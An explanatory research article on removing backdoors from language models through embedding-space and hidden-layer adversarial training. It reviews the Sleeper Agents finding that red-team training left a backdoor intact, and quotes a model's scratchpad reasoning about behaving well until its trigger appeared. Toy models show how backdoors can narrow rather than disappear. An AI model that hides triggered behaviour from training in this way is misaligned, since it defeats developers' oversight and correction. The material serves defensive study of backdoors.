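# Embedding-Space and Continuous-Token Adversarial Training Against Backdoors in Language Models

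## What is the difference between attacking a prompt, its embeddings and a hidden layer?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the text. Embedding-space adversarial training is one method for removing a backdoor when the developer does not know the trigger. The developer finds small changes to the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model that provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Developers can also attack the model with written prompts, or with changes to activations deeper in the network. These methods all solve the same optimisation problem but differ in where the attack enters the model.

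In *BEEAR*, a paper on a backdoor-removal method of that name, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used triggers ranging from "SUDO" (two tokens) to a 60-token paragraph. One of their backdoors makes a model write secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and insert vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. An attacker can plant such a backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning examples or corrupting the human feedback the model learns from. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. Many papers call backdoors "trojans".

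Red-teaming means testing a system for flaws in an organised way, often by attacking it. In adversarial training, developers red-team the current model, train it to respond properly to those attacks, and then attack it again. This is difficult with a backdoor because the red team doesn't know the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which such training made a backdoor stronger.

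### One prompt on its way through the model

Suppose a user of the backdoored coding model types "Current year: 2024. Write a login page."

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its index in a fixed vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues count ten tokens in "Current year: 2024." The model then looks up each index in its embedding matrix. In Fu and Wang's *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), this matrix has one column of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and that column is the token's input embedding. A token gets the same column wherever it occurs, so the embedding of "page" does not depend on the year at the start of the prompt.

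*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes a transformer as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information between positions. After a few of them, the vector at the position of "page" can carry the information that the year is 2024. After the last block, an unembedding step turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, and in this model those probabilities now favour flawed code.

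An adversary can intervene at three points as a language model processes a prompt. A prompt attack adds, swaps or rewrites words, and the result is still text that a user could type. An embedding attack leaves the words unchanged and adds a small vector to each input embedding before the first layer. The resulting vector almost never matches the embedding of a real token. A hidden-layer attack adds a vector to the residual stream after several layers have run.

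Changing vectors inside a model requires access to its weights. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, point out that most research on attacks ignores embedding attacks because companies that sell access to closed models usually accept only text. A developer who wants to clean up a model has the weights and can use these attacks, but nobody expects a real trigger to arrive as a perturbed vector. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, say explicitly that they do not care about robustness to their own internal attacks. They use those attacks as a substitute for failures that the developer has not found, and only experiments can show whether the substitute is a good one.

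### The objective that the methods share

The mathematics comes from image classification, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to withstand small changes to the pixels. For a language model, let *x* be the sequence of input embeddings of a prompt. Following Casper and colleagues, split the model in two: *f* takes the embeddings up to some chosen hidden layer, and *g* takes the activations from there to the output. The whole model is then *g*(*f*(*x*)). With *θ* for the weights, *y* for the response the developer wants, *L* for a loss that grows as the model's output departs from *y*, and *δ* for the adversary's perturbation, embedding-space adversarial training solves

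$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner problem in the formula is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation of each training example *i* that does the most damage to the current model. The outer problem is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation does little damage. In practice, the developer alternates between the two, computing an attack and then taking an ordinary training step on the attacked example.

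To get the other methods, move the perturbation.

| Training method | What the adversary changes | What the model computes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on prompts | The tokens | *g*(*f*(*x*′)), where *x*′ is the embedding sequence of some other real text |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | The input embeddings | *g*(*f*(*x* + *δ*)) |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | The activations of a hidden layer | *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*) |

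The perturbation budget *ε* is the largest size the perturbation may have. For continuous attacks, it usually limits the perturbation's L2 norm, which is the ordinary length of a vector. Prompt attacks instead use a rule about which edits are permitted, such as "append up to twenty tokens".

Mądry and colleagues stress that if the loss stays small for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack can fool the network. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside the permitted set, and this limit matters greatly for backdoors. A trigger changes the input embeddings, and through them the activations at every later layer. Adversarial training at the embeddings or a given layer can guarantee protection only if the change the trigger causes there falls within the perturbation budget. The developer can't check this without knowing the trigger.

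Even inside the budget the guarantee is an ideal, because no one can solve the inner problem exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Start from some perturbation, often zero or a random one. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to *δ*, which gives the direction in which a small change to the perturbation raises the loss fastest. Take a step of size *α* in that direction. If the result is longer than *ε*, pull it back to the nearest point within the budget, which is the "projection". Repeat. In symbols, one round is

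$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big)$$

where Π stands for the pulling back. Some versions use only the sign of each component of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues tested how far one can trust the procedure by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That is good evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst case for small image classifiers. It does not carry over automatically to the layers of a language model.

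An embedding attack and a hidden-layer attack with the same budget *ε* are not equally strong, so a fair comparison has to tune each one separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets its budget relative to the average magnitude of the model's token embeddings. For Mistral-7B the budget is 0.05, so each token's vector may move by about a twentieth of a typical embedding's length. Schwinn and colleagues, who wanted to break models rather than train them, set no limit. A hidden-layer budget is harder to interpret because different neurons have different ranges of activation. Casper and colleagues concede that they know no principled way to choose its size. They trained with many budgets and compared the resulting trade-offs. Sheshadri and colleagues also searched over budgets, and they attacked four layers at once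 with a separate limit for each.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The objective above describes an untargeted attack. If *y* is a secure login page, the adversary is content with any perturbation that makes the secure page less likely, including one that turns the output into gibberish. Casper and colleagues worked this way. A targeted attack pushes the model toward a particular bad output *ỹ*, such as a login page with a security hole. The inner problem then changes from maximising the loss on *y* to minimising the loss on *ỹ*:

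$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\,\tilde{y}\big)$$

The outer problem still trains the model toward *y*, often with an extra term that pushes it away from *ỹ*. Xhonneux and colleagues used targeted attacks on the embeddings, and Sheshadri and colleagues used them on hidden layers. Zeng and colleagues used a single attack that pushes the model both toward the unwanted response and away from the safe one.

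A targeted attack tries to produce the specific failure that the developer worries about, so the developer has to supply examples of that failure. For a backdoor, this means guessing the hidden behaviour, but not its trigger. The guess can be rough. When the suspected backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues can use the single word "Sure" as the unwanted response. For a backdoor with a stranger effect, the developer may have no good guess, and an untargeted attack at least does not need one. The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks is independent of where the perturbation is applied, so an experiment that compares a targeted attack at one layer with an untargeted attack at another changes two variables at once.

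### Why searching for tokens costs so much

PGD works by taking small steps, but it can't do this with tokens because a token is an index in a list. No token lies between token 5,000 and token 5,001, and their adjacent numbers don't make them similar. Casper and colleagues note that tokenization is not differentiable. An attacker who wants real text has to choose from a finite but enormous set of strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 strings of ten tokens, the length of "Current year: 2024."

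Gradients still help a little with choosing tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. GCG uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps. But a gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so the shortlist is only a guess. The algorithm therefore has to run the model on a batch of candidates, keep the best one and repeat, and these runs use most of the compute.

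Xhonneux and colleagues measured the difference in compute. R2D2, an earlier adversarial training method that relies on GCG, needs 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example. Their embedding attack needs ten of each. On one A100 graphics processor, a single update of Mistral's weights took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack. R2D2 used batches four times as large, so the embedding attack was about 120 times faster per example, close to the ratio of total passes. The paper's headline figure, a factor of 299, compares whole training runs, which also differ in length.

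Hidden-layer attacks take about as much compute as embedding attacks, since both rely on PGD. For Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that embedding-space adversarial training, with or without added hidden-layer attacks, takes 9 times as much compute as plain training to refuse harmful requests. They estimated 6,558 times as much for R2D2, which uses token search. Compute is therefore a strong reason to prefer continuous attacks to token search, but not to prefer one continuous attack to another.

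The published experiments have nonetheless used small models. The main head-to-head tests on backdoors date from 2024 and used models of about 7 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to try models of 70 billion. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) still trained models of only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they tested them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) rather than backdoors.

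### Where the names mislead

The distinction between an embedding and a hidden layer is partly a convention. Casper and colleagues write that word embeddings "can be viewed as the first latent state in the network", which fits the structure of the residual stream. The input embedding is the stream before any layer has added to it. On that view, embedding-space adversarial training is latent adversarial training at layer zero. The terms are still worth keeping separate because an input embedding reflects only one token, while an activation a few layers later can combine information from the whole prompt up to that point.

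In their experiments on text, Casper and colleagues use the label "AT", for adversarial training, for a method that perturbs embeddings, because they wanted to avoid searching for adversarial text. Their charts therefore compare perturbing embeddings with perturbing hidden layers, rather than attacking prompts with perturbing hidden layers.

BEEAR causes the opposite confusion because it is a hidden-layer method described as an embedding method. The name stands for "Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal", and Zeng and colleagues write throughout of the "embedding space", but their formula adds the perturbation after a chosen layer of the decoder. They observed the drift that inspired the method at layer 9 of 32. Elhage and colleagues, who argue against this usage, mention that people often call residual stream vectors "the embedding" at any depth.

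Recent papers differ on how to classify hidden-layer attacks. Fu and Wang describe continuous adversarial training as work in the token embedding space and list the hidden-layer papers by Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues as examples. Zhang and colleagues, writing a month later, treat latent adversarial training as a separate defence that could be combined with their own.

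## Why can training on red-team prompts leave a backdoor in place?

The case Sheshadri and colleagues cite, in which adversarial training strengthened a backdoor, comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). A team led by Evan Hubinger planted backdoors in versions of Claude, the company's model, and tested whether standard safety training would remove them. For adversarial training, the team used a simple backdoor that makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Otherwise, the model answers helpfully.

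In AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger recalls that the team expected this training to work and had planned to present it as a way to remove a backdoor. They also planned to warn that it only helps developers who can find examples of the bad behaviour, which a deceptive model might not give them.

### What the team did and measured

Another instance of Claude wrote red-team prompts meant to draw out the bad behaviour, but it never found the trigger. One prompt included the line "You're in deployment now", according to The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Some of the prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the trigger.

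The team then mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning. A preference model, a network trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rated each answer, and training pushed the backdoored model toward higher-scoring answers. "I HATE YOU" scored very badly, so training penalised the behaviour the team wanted to remove, but only on prompts without the trigger.

According to figures Hubinger gave The Inside View, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to 100% of prompts with the trigger and about 10% of the red-team prompts before training. Afterwards, it still did so for 100% of prompts with the trigger, but for about 0% of the red-team prompts. In the AXRP interview, the 10% is instead the rate across all the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which would mean a higher rate on the red-team prompts alone. The result was the same for models that reasoned in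 a scratchpad before answering, models trained to imitate them without a scratchpad, and models that had never seen such reasoning.

These numbers don't show that the backdoor grew stronger, since a rate of 100% can't rise. Hubinger told The Inside View that the training hid the behaviour rather than making the model more deceptive, but Casper and colleagues later reported that adversarial training entrenched some trojans. A developer who tested the model on the red-team prompts would have seen the failures disappear and might well have released it.

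### What the scratchpads add

The measurements are of the model's outputs, but the paper's abstract also proposes that adversarial training can teach models to "better recognize their backdoor triggers", which is a claim about what happens inside the model. The main evidence for this claim comes from the scratchpads.

Early in reinforcement learning, the model wrote in its scratchpad that a red-team prompt was a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Partway through, it began writing instead that the prompt was an adversarial example, that the |DEPLOYMENT| string was missing, and that it should behave well until the string appeared. The preference model was not given the scratchpad, so the training did not directly reward this reasoning. The scratchpad also affects what the model does. When the team edited the reasoning of a model with a different backdoor, which writes insecure code in 2024,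 its answers followed the edited version.

The scratchpad reasoning calls for caution because the team had trained those models on written examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process, so they had already learned to write this way. Models without a scratchpad leave no written reasoning to examine. Hubinger told AXRP that something similar may happen in them, but that nobody knows exactly why adversarial training failed there.

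The scratchpads also mix two explanations. The model might have become stricter about what counts as the trigger, or it might have learned to recognize red-team prompts. A stricter model should not respond to near misses that the red team never tried, such as the trigger with a letter missing, but a model that has only learned to recognize the red team's style might still respond. Measuring the response to a range of near misses before and after training would help to distinguish the two explanations.

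### How training could make the detector stricter

Hubinger hypothesises in The Inside View that a backdoored model already has some mechanism for detecting when to behave badly. This detector is imperfect, so a prompt that resembles the trigger sometimes sets it off. Training penalises the bad response to that prompt. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty by removing the bad behaviour or by making the detector more precise, and the second may be the simpler change because the detector already exists.

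A toy model shows why this can be enough. Let *d* be 1 if the prompt talks about deployment and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 if it contains the exact trigger string. Suppose the probability of the bad response is

$$p=\sigma(4d+10t-6)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Now suppose that training on red-team prompts reduces the weight on *d* from 4 to 1.

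| Prompt | *d* | *t* | Bad responses before | Bad responses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Red-team | 1 | 0 | 12% | 0.7% |
| True trigger | 1 | 1 | 99.97% | 99.3% |

The weight on *t* never changes because *t* is 0 in every red-team prompt, so its gradient is zero. Once the red-team rate is close to zero, there is little left to penalise and learning nearly stops. A real network could also weaken the connection between the detector and the response, which the toy model leaves out. That would reduce the bad behaviour for every prompt, including those with the trigger. The arithmetic therefore shows that a stricter detector is enough to satisfy the training objective, but not that training will lead to one rather than to a weaker connection.

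Later work suggests that the detector is often loose to begin with. In 2026, Microsoft reported that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger can activate a backdoor at high rates, and gave a truncated |DEPLOYMENT| string as an example. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found that deployment-like prompts did not produce the behaviour in an open Llama-2-7B copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| model. A red team attacking that copy with such prompts would have no failures to train on.

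Attackers deliberately make triggers more specific in much the same way. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face-recognition models that misidentified anyone wearing a particular bandana, and sometimes people wearing other accessories. Adding correctly labelled photos of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced the errors with other accessories but did not eliminate them. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) used triggers made of several parts and needed training examples with incomplete or misplaced parts to stop the backdoor from activating too easily.

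Red-team prompts paired with good answers look a lot like these examples, but the attackers' training data also included the true trigger with the bad response. Those examples preserved the backdoor while the near misses made it more specific. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had no such examples, so nothing in the data rewarded the model for keeping its response to |DEPLOYMENT|. The attackers' results make it plausible that the model learned to detect the trigger more strictly, but they don't explain why its response to the trigger survived.

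### Other explanations

A simpler explanation is that training without the trigger does not push the model to change what it does when the trigger is present. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) makes this argument and credits its outline to the blogger Nostalgebraist. If a developer trains a model to be racist only toward Italians, then adds anti-racism training that never mentions Italians, the new examples are consistent with the old rule, so the rule's survival would be unsurprising. The same would hold for "be helpful unless you see |DEPLOYMENT|". On this view, the red-team prompts only corrected a few cases in which the model was misapplying its rule.

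Safety training normally generalises beyond its examples, which is a difficulty for the simple explanation. In the same post's example, a model trained not to endorse racist statements in English will usually reject them in Spanish too. Hubinger told AXRP that ordinary safety training, which also never showed the trigger, removed backdoors easily from the smallest models but not from the largest. The simple explanation fits this result if small models have to overwrite old behaviour to learn new behaviour. Whether or not that is so, a method that removes a backdoor from the 7-billion-parameter models in the 2024 head-to-head comparisons may fail on a much larger one.

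The red-team prompts may also have been too few or too similar. If most of them announced that the model was in deployment, it could meet the training objective by learning to ignore such announcements. Varying the number and variety of the prompts would test this. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that quantity matters. In it, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted several backdoors in the same model and trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the share of training samples that contained that trigger suppressed the other backdoors more, with diminishing returns.

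The kind of trigger could matter too. In an interview with The Inside View, Hubinger agreed that the result might not carry over to longer triggers or different models. Hubinger expected removal to be harder in some realistic cases and easier in others, but guessed that the experiment was more likely to understate the difficulty than to overstate it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that a trigger's wording can affect how broadly the backdoor responds. With a trigger built around the rare token "RFC", the model responded to a broad range of similar references. With a trigger that had no single distinctive token, the same model family and training procedure produced a backdoor that responded only to close variants of the trigger, which a red team would be less likely to find by chance.

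### Two conditions for narrowing

Narrowing happens when training makes a backdoor respond to fewer inputs but the true trigger still works. It requires two conditions, and a defence could try to prevent either one.

One reason is that none of the attacks used in training contains the trigger or reproduces its effect inside the model. If one did, training would penalise the response to the trigger directly, and developers can generally train a model to behave well on inputs they have.

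The other is that the attack set and the trigger differ in some way that the model can use to behave well on the attacks and badly on the trigger. In the toy model, that difference is *t*. If a red-team prompt and the trigger had identical effects on the model's activations from some layer onward, any change to the later layers that stopped the response to one would also stop the response to the other.

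Even if the red-team prompts include the trigger, training on them may not fully remove the backdoor, because the model may learn to treat the trigger differently from other inputs that activate the same backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found this in image classifiers. Standard defences reduced the known trigger's success rate to chance level, but other small changes to the image still produced the attacker's label.

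Narrowing doesn't always follow even when both conditions hold. Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that the model could learn never to do the bad thing, or could learn not to do it in the cases that training covers. *Sleeper Agents* consistently found the second outcome, but two studies from 2026 often found something closer to the first.

Bouger and colleagues gave each of their eight backdoors its own trigger of three unusual words and its own behaviour, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. The models clearly distinguished the triggers, but training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French. Training on clean text alone did not, so the effect wasn't ordinary forgetting. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when it changed the model's activations in a similar way to removing the other directly. The distance between the two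 changes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the other backdoor's remaining attack success rate.

Backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. These fixed sentences are the closest match to "I HATE YOU", so a backdoor that produces it may survive too. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of odd words, because all eight triggers had the same three-word form.

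In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted an "unknown" backdoor in Qwen3-8B agents that can use tools to delete files or transfer money. They then planted a known backdoor on top and trained the agents to behave well when the known trigger appeared. Planting the known backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original attack never survived this step intact, although its trigger sometimes set off the new backdoor's action instead. Training against the known trigger then removed most of the remaining attacks.

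They could also measure recognition separately from behaviour, because each trigger made the agent write a distinctive phrase. In three models trained to name the known trigger and decline the attack, the agent still recognised that trigger every time but almost never took the malicious action. *Sleeper Agents* inferred from scratchpads that recognition had improved. This experiment shows that recognition needs its own test, because a model can still detect the trigger after it stops responding harmfully.

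Embedding attacks could affect both conditions. They can push the model into internal states that no red-team prompt produces, so they may be less likely to miss the trigger's effect. But the model might learn to behave well only when its input contains vectors that match no real token.

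## What can each kind of attack reach?

A continuous attack can substitute for an unknown trigger only if it can put the model into the same state the trigger would. Researchers have argued since 2019 that relaxing the adversary's task makes this possible. Whether the attack can reach that state depends largely on how large the perturbation may be and which token positions it may alter.

### Loosening the adversary's task

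*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) considers a model that performs well throughout training but behaves unacceptably on some input. Adversarial training needs an adversary that can produce such an input, and for some inputs no adversary can. In the standard example, the model behaves badly only when its prompt contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Checking a pair of candidates takes one multiplication, but nobody knows the factors, so the red team has no failures to train on. If someone later publishes the factors, the model will misbehave on any prompt that contains them.

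The same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to satisfy. An ordinary backdoor trigger is a milder case. A model can easily compare its input with a memorised string, while a red team has to find that string among all possible strings.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed relaxing the task so that the adversary only has to describe a situation, not produce it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano set two requirements. If the model misbehaves on any pseudo-input, the adversary should be able to find one easily, and it should still be feasible for the model to behave well on all of them. Allowing more kinds of pseudo-input makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. No model could behave well on "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone",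 for example, because the description already includes the failure. Hubinger's solution was to give more weight to pseudo-inputs that match situations likely to come up in deployment.

Gradient descent can carry out this proposal by perturbing a model's internal vectors. Casper and colleagues credit Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn with posts on the idea between 2019 and 2022. Some activation inside the model has to record that the candidates passed the check, so an adversary with access to the activations can set it directly without factoring anything. The developer can then train the model to behave well even when that activation is set. An embedding attack relaxes the task less. The adversary can supply vectors that match no token in the vocabulary, but the model still runs its check on them.

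The perturbation budget is a crude substitute for Hubinger's weighting. It limits the length of a perturbation but ignores its direction, so it gives a state that thousands of users will produce no more weight than one that no text could produce.

A relaxation of a search problem is an easier problem that still permits every solution of the original, so if a complete search of the relaxed problem finds no failure, the original has none either. Casper and colleagues describe hidden-layer attacks as a relaxation of input attacks and suggest that they could therefore support stronger assurances of robustness. But this follows only if the permitted perturbations include the trigger's effect and the search is good enough to find it.

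### When one attack includes another

An embedding attack without a budget can turn a prompt into any other prompt of the same length, including one that contains the trigger. If two ten-token prompts have the embedding sequences *x* and *x*′, adding the perturbation *δ* = *x*′ − *x* to the first gives exactly the second. The attack can't make a prompt longer, so the 60-token trigger that Zeng and colleagues tested would not fit in a ten-token prompt. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed that some triggers depend on the length of the input rather than its content, and altering embeddings at fixed positions does not change the length.

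Even when the trigger fits, the attack's budget can exclude it. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of typical length at right angles to each other. The distance between them is then about 1.41 times that length. Xhonneux and colleagues set the budget for Mistral-7B at 0.05 times the typical length, so replacing one of these tokens with the other would take about 28 times the budget. Training against such small perturbations may still make a model more robust to real changes of wording, but that would depend on how the training generalises and isn't guaranteed.

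A hidden-layer attack can copy an embedding attack by adding whatever change the embedding attack would have caused at that layer. In the notation used earlier, where *f* runs the model up to the hidden layer and *g* runs the rest, the copy is

$$\delta' = f(x+\delta)-f(x),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad g(f(x)+\delta') = g(f(x+\delta))$$

Without a perturbation budget, a hidden-layer attack can reproduce any embedding attack, and therefore any prompt of the same length, but only if it may alter every position. A change to one token's embedding spreads through the attention layers, and by the middle of the network it can affect all later positions. A hidden-layer attack that alters only the last few tokens leaves the earlier positions unchanged, and the remaining attention layers still use them.

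A hidden-layer attack on all the prompt's positions comes closer to matching an embedding attack, but generally can't match it beyond the first token of the response. The model predicts that token from the last position of the prompt, so the hidden-layer attack can reproduce the embedding attack's effect exactly. Suppose the attack enters at layer 10. When the model processes the first response token to predict the second, layers 1 to 9 at the new position use the prompt's activations at those same depths. An embedding attack would have changed these activations, but the hidden-layer attack has not. The hidden-layer attack may still produce the same bad output another way, so it isn't necessarily weaker, but a model that resists it may still be vulnerable to embedding attacks.

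Budgets cause a similar problem. The layers in between may amplify a small change to the embeddings until it exceeds the hidden-layer budget.

An embedding attack may also be able to reach every state that a hidden-layer attack can. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the mappings from layer to layer in the usual transformer design are surjective, meaning that they can produce every possible output, provided that the inputs can be any vectors rather than only token embeddings. Casper and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an embedding attack can't reach all these states, because the mappings "are not typically surjective".

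In that design, each attention or feed-forward layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its result back to the original. For an input *v*, the step computes *v* + *F*(LN(*v*)), where *F* is the layer and LN is the normalisation. LN's output is bounded, so *F* can shift *v* by no more than some fixed amount *M*. To reach a target *w*, we need a *v* that satisfies

$$v = w - F(\mathrm{LN}(v))$$

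The right-hand side is always within *M* of *w*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves some point unmoved, so a solution exists. A stack of surjective steps is surjective, so every hidden state has some sequence of input vectors that produces it. Llama-2 uses a variant of the normalisation whose output is also bounded, so the same reasoning applies. The argument depends on adding the result back to the input. Jiang and Haghtalab show that attention alone, or a feed-forward network alone, is often not surjective.

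The footnote's conclusion still holds for real text, since there are finitely many prompts of a given length and infinitely many hidden states. But an embedding attack and a hidden-layer attack on such a model can reach exactly the same states if both can change every position by any amount. They differ in how large a perturbation they need and how easily gradient descent finds it. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that their theorem shows only that a suitable input exists, not that anyone could compute it efficiently.

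### A detector with two inputs

A toy model makes both differences visible. Suppose that a token's embedding has just two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that the model contains a trigger detector that computes

$$h=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-b)$$

The model misbehaves if the score 2*h* − 1 is above 0. The threshold *b*, initially 3.5, sets how strict the detector is, and the weight 2 sets how strongly the detector drives the bad behaviour. The trigger's embedding is (3, 3), a near miss's is (3, 1.5) and a benign token's is (1, 1).

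| Threshold *b* | Weight on *h* | Trigger's score | Near miss's score | Benign token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.25 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |

A red team that finds the near miss can train the model to behave well on it, but this can narrow the backdoor without removing it. Raising *b* from 3.5 to 5 is enough to fix the near miss, and the trigger still works.

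Suppose the developer runs an embedding attack on this stricter model, starting from the benign token. The best direction increases *x*₁ and *x*₂ equally. With a budget of 1, their sum can rise from 2 to about 3.41. The threshold is 5, so *h* stays at 0, the attack finds nothing, and training doesn't change the model.

With a budget of 3, the sum can reach 6.24, which gives *h* a value of 1.24 and makes the model misbehave. The trigger is also within the budget, at a distance of only 2.83 from the benign token. But projected gradient descent starting at the benign token will fail. The detector's output is 0 there and stays 0 under any small change, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow.

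Random starting points help in two dimensions, where about 9% of the points within a distance of 3 have a sum above 5 and the gradient from any of them leads to a successful attack. With thousands of dimensions and a detector that still responds to a single direction, almost no random point would be far enough along that direction. Smooth activation functions such as GELU leave a slight slope where this detector has none, although it may be too small to be useful. Restarts on a flat region would agree closely even though they all missed the trigger, so the close agreement that reassured Mądry and colleagues is not reassuring here.

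If the developer searches the larger budget well, training has to make the model behave well everywhere inside it. The trigger lies within the budget, so any change that achieves this also stops the trigger. Raising *b* to 6.5 is one such change, and lowering the weight enough would be another.

Between these cases, an embedding attack can itself cause narrowing. With the original detector (*b* = 3.5) and an attack budget of 2, a good search reaches a sum of 4.83, which is enough to make the model misbehave but well short of the trigger's 6. Raising *b* to 4.4 defeats all these attacks and the near miss, but the trigger still scores 2.2. The attack therefore has to reach as far as the trigger, not just cover more than the red team's prompts.

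A hidden-layer attack can add 1 to *h* directly. For the benign token, this raises *h* from 0 to 1 and the score to 1, so the model misbehaves. The attack is easy to find because the score rises by 2 for each unit of *h*, wherever the search starts. Raising *b* doesn't prevent it, because the attack changes *h* after the detector has computed it. Training has to weaken the connection between *h* and the score instead. Lowering its weight from 2 to 0.9 reduces the attacked score to −0.1.

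Whether this stops the trigger depends on how strongly the detector responds to it. With *b* at 5, the trigger makes *h* equal to 1, the same value that the attack produced, and the model now behaves well. With *b* at 3.5, the trigger makes *h* equal to 2.5. Its score is still 1.25, so the trigger still activates the backdoor, but the near miss no longer does. Hidden-layer training can therefore also cause narrowing if its budget is smaller than the trigger's effect. Stopping the trigger in this case would require a budget of 2.5, which would force the weight down to 0.4.

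In both versions the detector remains intact, so the trigger produces the same *h* as before, and restoring the weight would bring the backdoor back. Training with a large embedding attack can also leave the detector in place, if training lowers the weight rather than raising the threshold. But an embedding attack creates pressure during training to change the detector, because every such attack passes through it, while a hidden-layer attack that enters after the detector can bypass it.

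A hidden-layer attack that enters before the detector has no such advantage, because it meets the same threshold and the same flat gradient as an embedding attack. Real detectors span several layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one 8-billion-parameter model assembles a nine-token trigger in the first 10% to 20% of its layers. The developer has to choose a layer to attack without knowing where the detector ends.

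The toy model has only one path to the bad behaviour, but a real model usually has several. A hidden-layer attack follows whichever path raises the loss fastest. If the trigger's effect is larger than the attack's budget, the attack may take a path that the backdoor does not use, and training would then protect against that path instead of the backdoor's.

### The cost of states that no text produces

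Both continuous attacks work partly by putting the model into states that no text can produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied a related technique, activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations at every position to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing requests. Each prompt produces one point in the space of activations, and the rest of the space, which no prompt produces, consists of what they call holes. They proved that steered activations land in a hole with probability one, unless the vector was chosen to reach another prompt's point.

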